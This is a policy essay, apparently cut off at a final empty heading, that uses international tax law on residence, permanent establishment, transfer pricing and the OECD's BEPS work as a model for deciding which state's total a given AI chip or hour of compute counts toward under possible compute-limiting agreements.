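# International tax rules for digital multinationals as a model for assigning AI compute to states

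## The problem of assigning compute, and how tax law assigns profit

Compute attribution is the rule that decides which state's total a given AI chip, or an hour of its use, counts toward. ("Compute" is short for computing power.) No treaty yet limits AI compute or divides it among states, but researchers have drafted agreements that would restrict it, and any version that gives each state its own figure will need such a rule. Corporate tax law has faced a closely related question for about a century. A multinational earns profit across many states at once, and those states have to settle which of them may tax it and how much each may take.

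Suppose a data centre with several thousand accelerators, the chips built for AI calculation, stands in one state, which supplies the power and could send inspectors. A leasing company in a second state holds legal title to the chips. The managers who decide what runs on them work at a head office in a third state, and most of the customers live in a fourth. Each of the four states could reasonably claim the compute as its own.

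These overlaps are common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects by number and 48 percent by investment value, which the study uses as a proxy for computing capacity. The estimate is rough because the researchers found no operator for 36 percent of the value. Even so, counting by location and counting by the operator's nationality would produce very different national totals. International law supports both methods, since a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad.

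Some governments already regulate computing power by who uses it as well as where it is. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule under which American suppliers need permission before they sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Voice of America's Ukrainian-language report *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Data centres must also check whether Chinese state enterprises own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. The same rule also applies a location test, requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

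### Why a limit needs a rule

Some compute agreements depend less than others on attributing compute to states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a measure of the total arithmetic performed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. These limits are the same everywhere, so applying them doesn't require a total for each state. Someone still has to decide which state registers the chips, admits the inspectors and answers for a breach, but the state where the chips are located is an obvious candidate.

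A quota such as "No state may have more than 200,000 accelerators" is meaningless until the parties agree which accelerators count as each state's. In the data-centre case, the 5,000 chips would add 20,000 to the world total if all four states had to count them, and zero if each state could assign them to one of the others. Under a cap, governments will usually prefer to have chips counted as another state's. If a higher count earned a state something, such as a larger vote or a larger future allowance, they would want the chips counted as their own. In tax, government tax offices nearly always want the larger share of the profit, while companies want it assigned elsewhere. A drafter who borrows from tax law has to keep this difference in mind, because the tax rules developed to deal with governments that claim too much.

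Chips are easier to count than profit. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute suits regulation because large clusters are hard to hide, hardware can be kept from a user in a way that data and algorithms cannot, computing power is measurable, and a few firms dominate key steps of the supply chain. Their list of possible policies includes an international chip registry and the redistribution of AI development among countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in more detail. Owners or data-centre operators would report which chips they own and where the chips are, and each sale would update the entries of both parties. Such a registry would be useful, but it would not settle whether compute should be assigned to the owner's state or to the state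 where the chips are located. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility and expressly sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. The engineering of chip tracking has received considerable attention, but it leaves open how to assign compute to states. Tax law has concentrated on the equivalent question for profit.

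### Residence, source, nexus and allocation

States tax companies on two grounds. Under residence taxation, a state taxes companies that belong to it, usually because they have their legal seat or management there, and it can tax their profit from anywhere in the world. Under source taxation, a state taxes profit that arises on its territory, even when the company belongs to another state. The two grounds correspond roughly to jurisdiction over nationals and over territory. Most states use both, so when a company is based in one state and trades in another, both states can claim full tax on the same profit.

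After the First World War those claims accumulated. *Prevention of International Double Taxation and Fiscal Evasion* (Carroll, 1939), a review of twenty years' work under the League of Nations, describes exporters whose combined taxes often exceeded half their income and, with certain surtaxes, all of it. The country of sale tended to claim the whole profit above the cost of production. The country of production held that most or all of the same profit came from its factories. If the head office was in a third country, that country taxed the total. Some governments claimed tax from foreign firms merely for soliciting sales on their territory.

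Two different disputes are tangled together in that account, and tax lawyers keep them apart. Nexus is the link between a company and a state that entitles the state to tax it at all. Allocation is the division of the profit among the states that have passed this test. A firm that has only solicited orders raises a question of nexus. A firm with a factory in one state and a sales office in another raises a question of allocation, since nobody doubts that both states may tax something. Under most treaties the nexus for business profit is a permanent establishment: a fixed place of business, or a dependent agent who regularly concludes contracts for the firm. (Whether a room of servers is enough has been a live question since the early days of e-commerce.)

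This separation is worth copying in a compute agreement, which could first settle which links give a state any claim, whether location, title, control or customers, and then how much of the count to assign for each link. If drafters merge the two steps, every argument over a small share will become an argument over whether the state has any claim. Chips are harder to divide than profit, so a rule that counts whole chips will probably have to assign each one to a single state, whereas a rule that counts hours of use can divide the hours among several.

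Allocation becomes harder when the business is a group of companies, as almost every large business is. Tax law treats each company in the group as a separate taxpayer, with its own residence, contracts and accounts, which lawyers call the separate-entity approach. Tax collectors at first resisted this approach. Carroll recounts that firms formed local subsidiaries to keep their assets and accounts in one country separate from the rest, and that tax collectors responded by treating the subsidiary as a mere "organ" of the foreign parent, or the two as an "economic unity". A League draft of 1927 still listed affiliated companies among the permanent establishments of a foreign enterprise. The 1928 texts dropped them because the delegates had accepted that such companies were independent legal persons. Since then, a group has been able to influence where its profit appears by deciding which subsidiary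 owns an asset or signs a contract.

The main safeguard is the arm's length principle, which requires companies in one group to price dealings with each other as unrelated companies would. Suppose a leasing company charges a sister company 100 million dollars a year for chips that an outsider would rent out for 60 million. The tax authority in the sister's state can refuse the extra 40 million as an expense and tax it as the sister's profit. Setting and checking such prices is called transfer pricing. A League draft convention of 1933, revised in 1935, already credited a permanent establishment with the income that an independent enterprise would earn from similar activities under similar conditions, and it let tax authorities correct prices that departed from this standard. Carroll notes that the League's Fiscal Committee firmly opposed dividing the whole enterprise's income among countries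 by fractions, a method now called formulary apportionment. The draft allowed it only as a last resort.

The arm's length principle is not enough for assigning compute to states. If a parent sells its chips to a subsidiary abroad at a fair price, the parent receives their full value in money, and the tax authority has little to complain about. But in a chip count based on ownership, the sale moves all of those chips from one state's total to another's, and correcting the price would not move them back. An ownership rule for compute would therefore need some test of who really controls the chips.

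### The League of Nations compromise

The tax treaties in force today go back to work that the League of Nations, the interwar forerunner of the United Nations, began in 1921. Its Financial Committee asked four economists for general principles. The resulting *Report on double taxation submitted to the Financial Committee* (Bruins, Einaudi and colleagues, 1923) describes a case much like the data centre above. Income may come from trade or crops in one country and be held as securities in a strong box in a second, while the people whose direction makes the business profitable may work in a third and the owner may live in a fourth.

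The economists' answer was "economic allegiance": a taxpayer owes something to every state in which he has economic interests. Nationality alone is a poor guide to those interests, so the economists proposed four questions: where the wealth is produced, where it is located after production, where the rights to it can be enforced, and where its owner lives and spends it. They gave most weight to production and the owner's residence. Ideally, a person's whole ability to pay would be "taxed only once", and the states would divide the liability according to his interests in each.

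The economists admitted that this settled little. They wrote that dividing one business profit among the operations that produced it may be said "almost to baffle analysis". They described an estate in Java with a local manager, a board of directors in Amsterdam and a shareholder in London, and could not say whether production ended in Java or whether the directors in Amsterdam were an essential part of it. They also asked what a country should receive if the work on its soil went well but bad selling elsewhere wiped out the profit. A drafter who tries to determine by analysis which single state a chip belongs to should expect the same trouble. The chips, the directors and the customers are all necessary to the service, but their being necessary doesn't show how much of it to attribute to each.

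Countries settled by political negotiation what economic theory had not resolved. The economists recommended that, where countries felt able to, the state of origin should exempt non-residents and leave the tax to the state of residence. A committee of tax officials from seven European countries then reported in the League of Nations' *Double Taxation and Tax Evasion* (1925). By Carroll's account, the officials thought the exemption could hardly work between debtor and creditor countries, since the debtor would give up most of the revenue. They also proposed that a company should belong to the state of its real management and control, so that it would gain nothing by moving its nominal headquarters to a country with lower taxes. That proposal still matters. In October 1928, experts from 27 countries met in Geneva and adopted three model conventions on income and property taxes, because states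 that lent capital and states that needed it could not agree on one.

Under the resulting bargain, the source state has the first claim on active business income, and the residence state has the first claim on passive income (Avi-Yonah and Kim, 2025, *The Ancien Régime, 1923–1979*). Active income is the profit from running a business, which the source state can tax only if the business has a permanent establishment there. Passive income is the return on investments, such as interest and dividends.

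How much of this the four economists caused is debatable. *Tax In History*, an article for the centenary of their report, treats the report as the foundation of the international tax regime. Jogarajan (2013), in *Stamp, Seligman and the Drafting of the 1923 Experts' Report*, calls it a seminal work in the intellectual debate but says its practical effect on treaties is open to some question. The more cautious reading fits events better, since the officials declined to adopt the economists' preferred remedy as a general rule.

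Today's treaties follow two model treaties. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes one, and the United Nations publishes the other, which leaves somewhat more tax with the source state. Avi-Yonah and Kim count over 3,000 bilateral treaties that embody the old bargain. The League of Nations had wanted a general convention instead of bilateral treaties. An earlier attempt at one, signed in Rome in 1922 by Italy and the states that succeeded Austria-Hungary, took effect only between Italy and Austria.

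International taxation can work through separate bilateral agreements, because two governments can fix an overlap between their tax claims without consulting anyone else. This approach would work less well for a worldwide cap on compute. If one pair of states counts chips by location and another pair counts them by ownership, a cluster that involves both pairs can be counted twice or not at all. Compute rules would therefore need the kind of common definition that tax negotiators tried and failed to agree on.

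### BEPS and the two pillars

Base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS, is the OECD's name for arrangements that move taxable profit out of the states where a group does its business, typically into subsidiaries in low-tax states. The OECD opened its project against them in 2013 with the report "Addressing Base Erosion and Profit Shifting". Wells and Lowell, in *Income Tax Treaty Policy in the 21st Century*, wrote at the time that the United States had tried repeatedly to stop such erosion for almost all the time since the First World War, and that the same problems remained. The project ended in 2015 with 15 actions. These tightened the definition of a permanent establishment and the transfer pricing rules, and introduced the country-by-country report, a yearly return in which a large group shows its revenue, profit, tax, staff and tangible assets for each state. They kept the separate-entity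 approach and the arm's length principle. Jogarajan dates the Inclusive Framework, through which countries outside the OECD and the G20 joined the negotiations, to 2016. It now has 147 members.

BEPS largely left unresolved what a state may tax when a foreign company has many customers there but no establishment. In October 2021, more than 130 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed on a two-part outline. Pillar One includes Amount A, which would let market states tax a slice of the largest groups' profit, and Pillar Two is a minimum tax of 15 percent in each state where a large group operates. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) anticipated a signing ceremony for the Amount A convention by the end of that year and entry into force in 2025. Countries then missed a June 2024 deadline for final agreement, as Bunn and Bray record in *The Latest on the Global Tax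 Agreement*. Pillar Two took effect in its first countries in 2024, and by August 2025, 65 countries had drafted or adopted laws for it. The minimum tax could begin with a group of willing states, whereas Amount A needed a treaty that included the home states of most of the largest groups.

### One cloud group in four states

This section compares the rules by applying each one to the same hypothetical cloud group, which has 100,000 identical accelerators and operates in four states. The chips are identical to keep the arithmetic simple. A real agreement would first have to convert different chip models into a common unit.

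| State | Role | Accelerators located there | Share of staff and payroll | Share of use, by customers' location |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Parent state | 50,000 | 60% | 40% |
| B | Host state | 40,000 | 5% | 5% |
| C | Low-tax hub | 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| D | Market state | 0 | 30% | 50% |
| Total | | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

Some of the chips are owned or controlled from a different state than the one they are in. The group's leasing subsidiary in C holds legal title to all 50,000 chips in B and C. The parent company in A holds title to the chips in A and decides how the group uses all 100,000, including the subsidiary's.

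The simplest rule assigns each chip to the state where it is located: 50,000 to A, 40,000 to B, 10,000 to C and none to D. An inspector could check these figures by walking through the buildings, and they add up to 100,000, so each chip is counted exactly once. But the rule assigns B 40 percent of the group's compute, although B has 5 percent of the staff, 5 percent of the use and no say in what the chips do. It assigns none to D, whose customers use half of the group's compute.

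## Deciding what a compute count is for, and how compute is counted now

Counting the cloud group's chips by location assigns 40,000 to the host state B and none to the market state D. That is the right count if the parties want to know how many of the chips B's government could seize, but a poor one if they want to know whose citizens benefit from the group's compute. Tax law gives drafters little help in choosing a purpose, because governments divide taxable profit mainly to tax it. A compute count could serve at least four purposes, which favour different links between a chip and a state.

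### What a count could be for

Setting a ceiling is the most demanding use of a compute count. Negotiators need a figure that inspectors can check and that companies can't change by signing a contract, and counting chips by location meets both conditions. But it works badly if the aim is to stop one government from commanding too much AI. State A could stay below its ceiling while its companies put every new data centre in B or C and ran it from home. A ceiling meant to prevent this would have to count chips by their operator, or by whoever controls the operator.

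An agreement might instead promise each state a minimum share of the world's compute, in which case who uses the compute matters more. D has no chips, but its customers already use half of the group's capacity, so it is hard to see why D should have priority for more. D's government could reply that a foreign company can withdraw the service, and that the jobs went elsewhere. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives three reasons why location matters even when customers can use compute remotely: a nearby data centre responds faster, it can bring jobs and investment, and the host government can enforce its rules there. Faster service and jobs belong in a count of benefits, but the power to enforce rules is a matter of control.

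A record of control would show who could switch the chips off in an emergency. It would need to name both the operator, which can cut off a customer through software, and the host state, which can cut off the electricity. A record can list one chip under several states without difficulty. This is harder with a ceiling on each state's compute, because a chip listed under two states would count against both allowances.

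Providing a statistic is the least demanding use of a compute count. In 2023 the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* reported that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. Even a rough count helps a government plan data centres, and nobody gains much by distorting it. But if negotiators later use the same figures to set limits, governments and companies will have a reason to distort them, and the figures' past reliability as statistics won't be much reassurance.

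### How a ceiling reverses the incentive

Each government would want a high count when negotiating a share of benefits and a low one when negotiating a ceiling. The table illustrates this with the cloud group's figures, applying four possible rules to the same 100,000 accelerators. Counting by control assigns all of them to state A, where the parent company decides how the group uses them. Counting by use converts each state's share of use into a number of chips.

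| State | By location | By legal title | By control | By use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (parent) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| B (host) | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| C (low-tax hub) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| D (market) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

Suppose a higher count earns a state a larger share of some benefit. A would argue for counting by control, B by location, C by legal title and D by use, because each state has its highest figure in a different column. Tax negotiators faced a similar situation in the 1920s.

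Suppose the count applies to a ceiling. B, C and D have a count of zero under the control rule, so they could agree on it quickly. A would have to accept a count of 100,000 chips under that rule. It would do best under the use rule, which still gives it 40,000. The three states could outvote A, but the agreement would achieve little if A stayed out, because A's company runs all the chips.

The reversed incentive also weakens enforcement. If the leasing subsidiary in C overcharges the parent, A's tax office loses revenue and so has a reason to investigate. Under a compute ceiling, an undercount in B benefits both the group, which can install more chips, and B's government, which keeps more of its allowance. Other states would want to correct the figure, but they can't enter the buildings or demand the accounts. A ceiling would therefore need inspectors, or sales records from chip makers, that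 are independent of the state being counted.

The tax precedent is therefore more useful for an agreement to share benefits than for a ceiling, which is more likely to leave chips that no state admits to. Drafters could try to balance the incentives to hide chips and to exaggerate by using one count for both purposes, so that a state that hid chips to stay under its ceiling would also lose part of its benefits. This might help with states close to the ceiling, but states far below it would lose nothing from a higher count and would still exaggerate.

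### Counting chips and measuring profit

The group's profit in B depends on accounting decisions, such as how quickly it writes off the cost of its chips, when it records revenue and what its subsidiaries charge each other. Two competent accountants could reach different profit figures from the same events, but they should agree on how many chips are in the building. Moving those chips to another state also takes transport, installation and usually some paperwork.

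Use can move much faster. A job that runs in B in the morning can run in A in the afternoon without anyone shipping a chip. If the count depended on where the work ran, the group could shift work out of B shortly before the day of the count and shift it back afterwards. A yearly return would miss this, so a rule based on use would need continuous logs. Cloud companies should have much of the information, because customers of the large public clouds have to choose the place where their work runs, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). (Public clouds are commercial services that rent out computing on demand.)

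Lehdonvirta and colleagues also warn against treating compute as a uniform commodity. A chip or system that is good at one kind of task may be bad at another, so two states with the same number of chips, or even the same total operations per second, may not be equally able to train a large model. Exchange rates make profits comparable across states, but a compute agreement would have to set its own conversion rates between chip models, and each rate would favour states that own one model over states that own another.

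### What the existing counts measure

Researchers at Oxford and the OECD have made the most systematic attempts to count AI compute by state. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed the cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres in one area) of six large providers, three American and three Chinese. They then checked which regions had any of five Nvidia chip models for rent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and at least one of the chips was available in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries.

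China had 27 of those regions and the United States had 22. The H100, then the most powerful of the five chips for training, was available in eight regions in the United States, one in the Netherlands and none in China. Neither count shows how many chips a region contains. The researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, but none could or would give a number, because the companies treat it as highly confidential. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves.

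The OECD worked with Oxford University Innovation to turn this approach into a regular statistic, and *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* sets out the method. The first version covered nine providers with over 70 percent of world spending on public cloud services. The OECD now collects the data automatically from the public interfaces of seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. It counts availability zones, which are smaller units within a cloud region, and sorts them into four tiers according to whether their chips can train AI models, adjust existing ones, only run them, or do no AI work at all. (Zones without any GPUs form a separate category.)

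Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, so a zone with one H100 gets the same tier as a zone with 50,000. The OECD says that its figures show which chips are available but not how many, and that each set is a snapshot of offers that change often. The figures may be enough for a government that wants to know whether local firms can rent training chips nearby. But they couldn't support a ceiling, because a state could increase its chips a hundredfold in existing zones without changing its count.

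In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu extend the census beyond location. They distinguish how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and that of the companies that supply the chips. They conclude that which of these levels is right depends on a government's aims. A treaty drafter has to solve the same problem first.

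Their census covered nine providers and found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China had 22 and the European Union had 27. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify if a country must both host the data centres and have a domestic company running them. The researchers note that this is partly because they chose large providers, which leaves out small local firms. The choice of providers also affects comparisons over time. The 2023 census found only 11 regions with GPUs in the EU, but it covered no European providers and the later one covered three, so new construction can't account for the whole difference.

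Counting by chip supplier would concentrate the totals even more. Among the 775 data-centre projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues studied, every AI project with information about its GPUs used American designs. A rule that assigned chips to the designer's state would give the United States nearly all of them, and the parties would learn very little about who runs them. The supplier's government has considerable power over future deliveries, but less over hardware already installed.

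### How far the totals move

Richardson and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how much it matters whether compute is counted by location or by operator. They searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, worth 360 billion dollars in total. A government or company from another country had some role in 537 of the projects.

To estimate American reach worldwide, the researchers started with a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, which puts 54 percent of the world's compute capacity in the United States. They then added the 48 percent of foreign capacity, by investment value, that US companies operate:

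0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The American share rises from 54 to about 76 percent. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, US companies operate 56 percent of those abroad, measured by value, and the same calculation gives an American share of 80 percent.

The calculation counts all compute on American soil, including whatever foreign companies run there, and adds what American companies run elsewhere. It therefore measures how much compute the United States could reach through either location or operator, which isn't quite a count by operator. If every other state kept its own total by location, the world's shares would add up to 122 percent. A true operator count would subtract foreign-run capacity in the United States, but the study has no figure for that because it left out American sites.

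The estimate is also sensitive to missing data. The calculation treats the 36 percent of investment value without a known operator as non-American. Where the researchers could identify an operator, US companies had about 75 percent of the value. If they had the same share of the rest, the American total would be above 88 percent. But the researchers think 76 percent could be too high, because China publishes so little about its data centres. Some of the money is for projects that companies had only planned, and construction costs vary between countries. The figures are not accurate to the nearest percent, but a gap of 20 points or more between the two methods is probably real.

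"Operator" is also a loose term here. The researchers applied it to any company that ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. When one firm maintains the building and another rents out the chips, a treaty would have to specify which one counts as the operator.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States came close to putting a compute count into law in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule capped most countries' imports of advanced AI chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the aim was to protect national security while making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

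That aim explains which links the rule used. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the official text that it wanted the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models to stay in places with a low risk of theft or diversion, so the rule took into account where the chips were located. The Bureau also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries, so the rule also took into account where a buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The rule gave much less weight to ordinary customers. It put no new restrictions on people who used AI models remotely through applications, but it did restrict renting out enough compute to train the most advanced models.

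The rule sorted the world into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if their ultimate parent was also based in one of those countries. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country received the same ceiling for 2025 to 2027, which was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), a score for a chip's computing power. An H100 scores roughly 15,800 TPP, so the ceiling equalled about 50,000 H100s. The bureau could as much as double the ceiling for a country whose government gave security assurances.

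The country ceiling covered only some of the chips in a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips exported under an ordinary licence counted towards the host country's ceiling, but chips belonging to "validated end users" did not. Validated end users were data-centre companies that had passed a security review, and they had their own limits.

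| Owner of the chips | Limit | Counts toward the host country's ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Company with an ordinary licence | 790 million TPP for the whole country up to 2027 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | No |
| Universal validated end user, with headquarters in a partner country or the US | At most 25% of the group's compute outside the 19 listed countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them; a US company must also keep at least half in the US | No |

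By 2027, one national validated company could have held compute in its host country equal to more than six times that country's ceiling. The bureau planned to track each ceiling by adding up licensed chips, which would have missed small purchases, because a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Thirty buyers at that limit would together have imported more than the country's three-year allowance.

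Suppose the cloud group's accelerators are all H100s, A is the United States, and B and C are outside the 19 listed countries. With an ordinary licence, the group's 40,000 chips in B would take up about four-fifths of B's ceiling. If the group became a universal validated end user, none of them would count toward B. But the group would break its own limits, because half of its compute is outside the listed countries, 40 percent in B and 10 percent in C. Transferring legal title to the subsidiary in C wouldn't help, because the percentage limits applied to everything the parent and its subsidiaries owned. This approach handles internal sales better than the arm's length principle does. It might not have dealt with chips rented from an outside owner, though, since the group's total included only what it owned. The rule did require both owner and operator to obtain validated status when they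 were different companies.

The rule was less careful about how to count chips. It described the country ceiling as an installed base, meaning the chips in place, but counted only chips exported after the rule took effect. Another passage said that the bureau would add up the licences issued in a calendar year, which doesn't fit a ceiling that covers three years. Chips that broke, moved or changed hands would stop counting, which makes sense only if someone reports the change and the next owner's total goes up.

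The reversed incentive was present but had less effect than it would in a treaty. A host country that wanted more chips gained when they arrived through validated companies, because those chips stayed off its total. But the United States did the counting, had the exporters' purchase orders, and could refuse to supply more chips. Parties to a treaty would lack these advantages unless the states that make the chips joined and shared their sales records.

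No one can say how well the ceilings would have worked. Shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. An unofficial copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still included the requirement that applicants calculate TPP separately for each country with an allocation.

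Later American rules still combine location and headquarters. A licensing rule published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) covers certain chips going to Macau and the embargoed countries. Its conditions are meant to keep a destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a comparison by location. The rule also covers companies with headquarters or a parent in those places, even when the chips would go somewhere else. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds the customer's nationality.

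## Deciding whether equipment creates a presence in the host state

The permanent establishment test in Article 5 of the OECD's model treaty is the closest thing in tax law to a rule about where compute is. A host state's tax office has to show that a foreign company meets this test before it can tax the company's business profits, whereas American officials could simply decide that a chip's location counted.

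### The test in Article 5

Article 5 requires a fixed place of business through which the company carries on all or part of its business. The OECD's *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment*, the official guide to the article, explains each part of that wording.

Almost anything physical can be a place of business, including premises, machinery, floor space or a pitch in a market. It doesn't matter whether the company owns the place, rents it or uses space in another firm's building.

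The place must also be fixed, meaning it has a particular location and lasts for some time. States have not usually found a permanent establishment where the business lasted less than six months, although repeated short stays can be counted together. Equipment doesn't have to be bolted down, and a server that could be moved can still count as fixed if the company doesn't actually move it. The location must also be inside the state's territory. OECD members do not accept that a satellite in geostationary orbit is in any state's territory, so a compute rule based purely on location would not assign a chip in such an orbit to any state.

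Most disputes about data centres are about whether the site is at the company's disposal. The company needs no legal right to the site, and can have a permanent establishment there even if it occupies the site illegally. *Unpacking Home Office Permanent Establishment Guidance* (2026) explains that the company does need effective power to use the site at its own discretion. A haulier that delivers to a customer's loading dock every day for years doesn't have that power. But an office at a newly acquired subsidiary can be the company's permanent establishment if the company's employee has long-term use of it to check that the subsidiary keeps its contracts with the company.

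OECD members disagree about when a business has a permanent establishment in a state. Under the OECD Commentary, a painter who spends three days a week for two years in a client's office building has one there, but Germany rejects that example.

The company must then carry on its business through the place. This usually involves staff, but automatic equipment can be enough. A firm that installs vending machines abroad may have a permanent establishment if it runs them for its own account, but not if it leases them to others.

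Finally, Article 5 exempts places where the company does only preparatory or auxiliary work, such as storing goods or collecting information. Whether work is auxiliary depends on what the company sells.

### Servers and websites

The OECD published a first draft on e-commerce in 1999 and a revised one, *The Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition*, in March 2000. According to a summary from San José State University, the first draft assumed that the existing concept of permanent establishment should continue to apply to e-commerce, and didn't address how much income to assign to a server. The OECD added its conclusions to the Commentary in January 2003.

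A website cannot be a place of business, because it is software and data with no location of its own. The server that stores the website has a location, so the server can be a permanent establishment of the company that operates it, even if nobody works there. The OECD compares such a server to automatic pumping equipment used to extract natural resources.

A company that pays a provider to host its website normally has no presence at the server, even if it chose the server and the location. The provider is not usually its dependent agent either, since the provider hosts many customers' sites and signs no contracts in their names. The OECD applies the same reasoning to mobile phone roaming. Customers traveling abroad use a foreign network that their own phone company neither operates nor can physically access, so the network is not at that company's disposal.

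The exemption for auxiliary work covers an online shop's server if it only displays a catalogue, but not if it also concludes the sale, takes the payment and delivers the product. It doesn't cover a hosting company's servers, because running servers is the company's business.

In *Permanent establishments series 2 data centers and PE risks*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff applies these rules to American AI and cloud companies with servers in Europe. Servers a company has for its exclusive use tend to meet the test, but shared cloud capacity usually doesn't, because the customer has no particular server or site at its disposal.

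Several governments reject parts of this. HMRC, the British tax authority, holds that a server alone cannot be a permanent establishment of a business that sells through a website on it, whether the business owns or rents the server. This leaves open how the rule applies to businesses that sell computing itself. Chile and Greece accept only some of the OECD's interpretations, and Mexico and Portugal reserve the right not to follow them.

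Other states want a wider test. Australia reserves the right to find a permanent establishment wherever a company operates "substantial equipment" with some continuity, and New Zealand reserves the right to find one where a company uses or leases such equipment for more than six months. These differences are another reason for a worldwide chip count to use a common definition.

### When a local company owns the data centre

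Suppose the foreign parent has a subsidiary in the host state that owns the data centre and sells hosting to the parent. The host state can tax the subsidiary as a resident company without having to find a permanent establishment. But the subsidiary's profit comes from its hosting fee, and the much larger income from cloud customers may go to the parent. The host state can tax that income only if the parent has a presence there.

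A subsidiary's equipment usually doesn't give its parent a presence in the host state. Each company in a group has to meet the test separately, and owning a subsidiary is not enough. The parent would need to have the subsidiary's premises at its disposal and carry on its own business there. If the subsidiary provides a service on its own premises with its own staff, the parent is only a buyer, however much it benefits. The cloud group's customers are even less likely to have a presence, since they buy from the parent and have no power over the building.

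*Danish Tax Board rules datacenter does not create PE for nonresident taxpayer* (2016), by the accounting firm EY, describes a Danish subsidiary that operated a data centre for its foreign parent under a hosting agreement. The Tax Board found that the parent had no permanent establishment in Denmark, even though it controlled the data centre remotely.

The Board reached the same result on 25 August 2020. According to Orbitax's *Danish Tax Board Holds Data Center Does Not Constitute a Permanent Place* (2020), a group had set up a Danish company to own and maintain a data centre and provide hosting to a foreign company in the group. The Danish company's services included installing hardware, connecting servers and storing data. EY's *Danish Tax Board rules Danish data center does not create a PE* adds that the Danish company was to own or lease the servers, operate them and charge market prices.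 The ruling confirmed the 2016 one and another from 2015.

These rulings come from one country, and in 2020 the Board was judging a planned arrangement on facts submitted to it. Still, they follow from the OECD's approach, which depends on who has power over a place. For AI governance, it may matter more who can decide what the chips compute, and someone on another continent can do that. A compute agreement that borrowed the disposal test would have to define disposal as power over what the chips compute as well as over the building. Otherwise a group could direct 40,000 chips from abroad while its parent company had no presence in the host state.

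### Splitting a business into exempt pieces

The exemption for auxiliary work gave companies another way to avoid a permanent establishment. A group could put its warehouse in one company and its sales office in another, and argue that the warehouse, taken alone, was auxiliary. Action 7 of the BEPS project proposed a rule against this, which the OECD (2017) added to its model treaty as paragraph 4.1. Under that paragraph, a place loses the exemption if the company, or a closely related one, carries on complementary business in the same state and the combined activity is more than auxiliary.

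In a 2022 case, the Danish tax authority applied the new rule to an Irish company whose group also had a sales company in Denmark that handled marketing and pricing. The authority held that the Irish company's storage facility and employees could amount to a permanent establishment (Orbitax, *Danish Tax Authority Holds Storage Facility and Employees May Constitute Permanent Establishment*, 2022).

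A United Nations (2023) paper on the UN model treaty describes the changes as prospective only, so they don't affect how officials read older treaties. States can amend many old treaties at once through a multilateral convention, which is how the rule came to apply between Denmark and Ireland. But some states, including Luxembourg and Sweden, reserve the right to omit paragraph 4.1. The rule also doesn't affect the data-centre subsidiary, because that arrangement doesn't rely on the exemption for auxiliary work.

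An obvious way to avoid any compute rule with a size threshold would be to split up the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires monitoring for concentrations of more than 16 H100s. A group might place 15 chips in each of a thousand networked rooms, with each room owned by a different subsidiary. Counting the chips of closely related companies together would address the split between subsidiaries, and paragraph 4.1 of the tax rule offers tested wording for this. But that paragraph combines activities only within one state, so a compute rule that copied it would still miss a cluster divided between states B and C.

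### What the 2025 update changed

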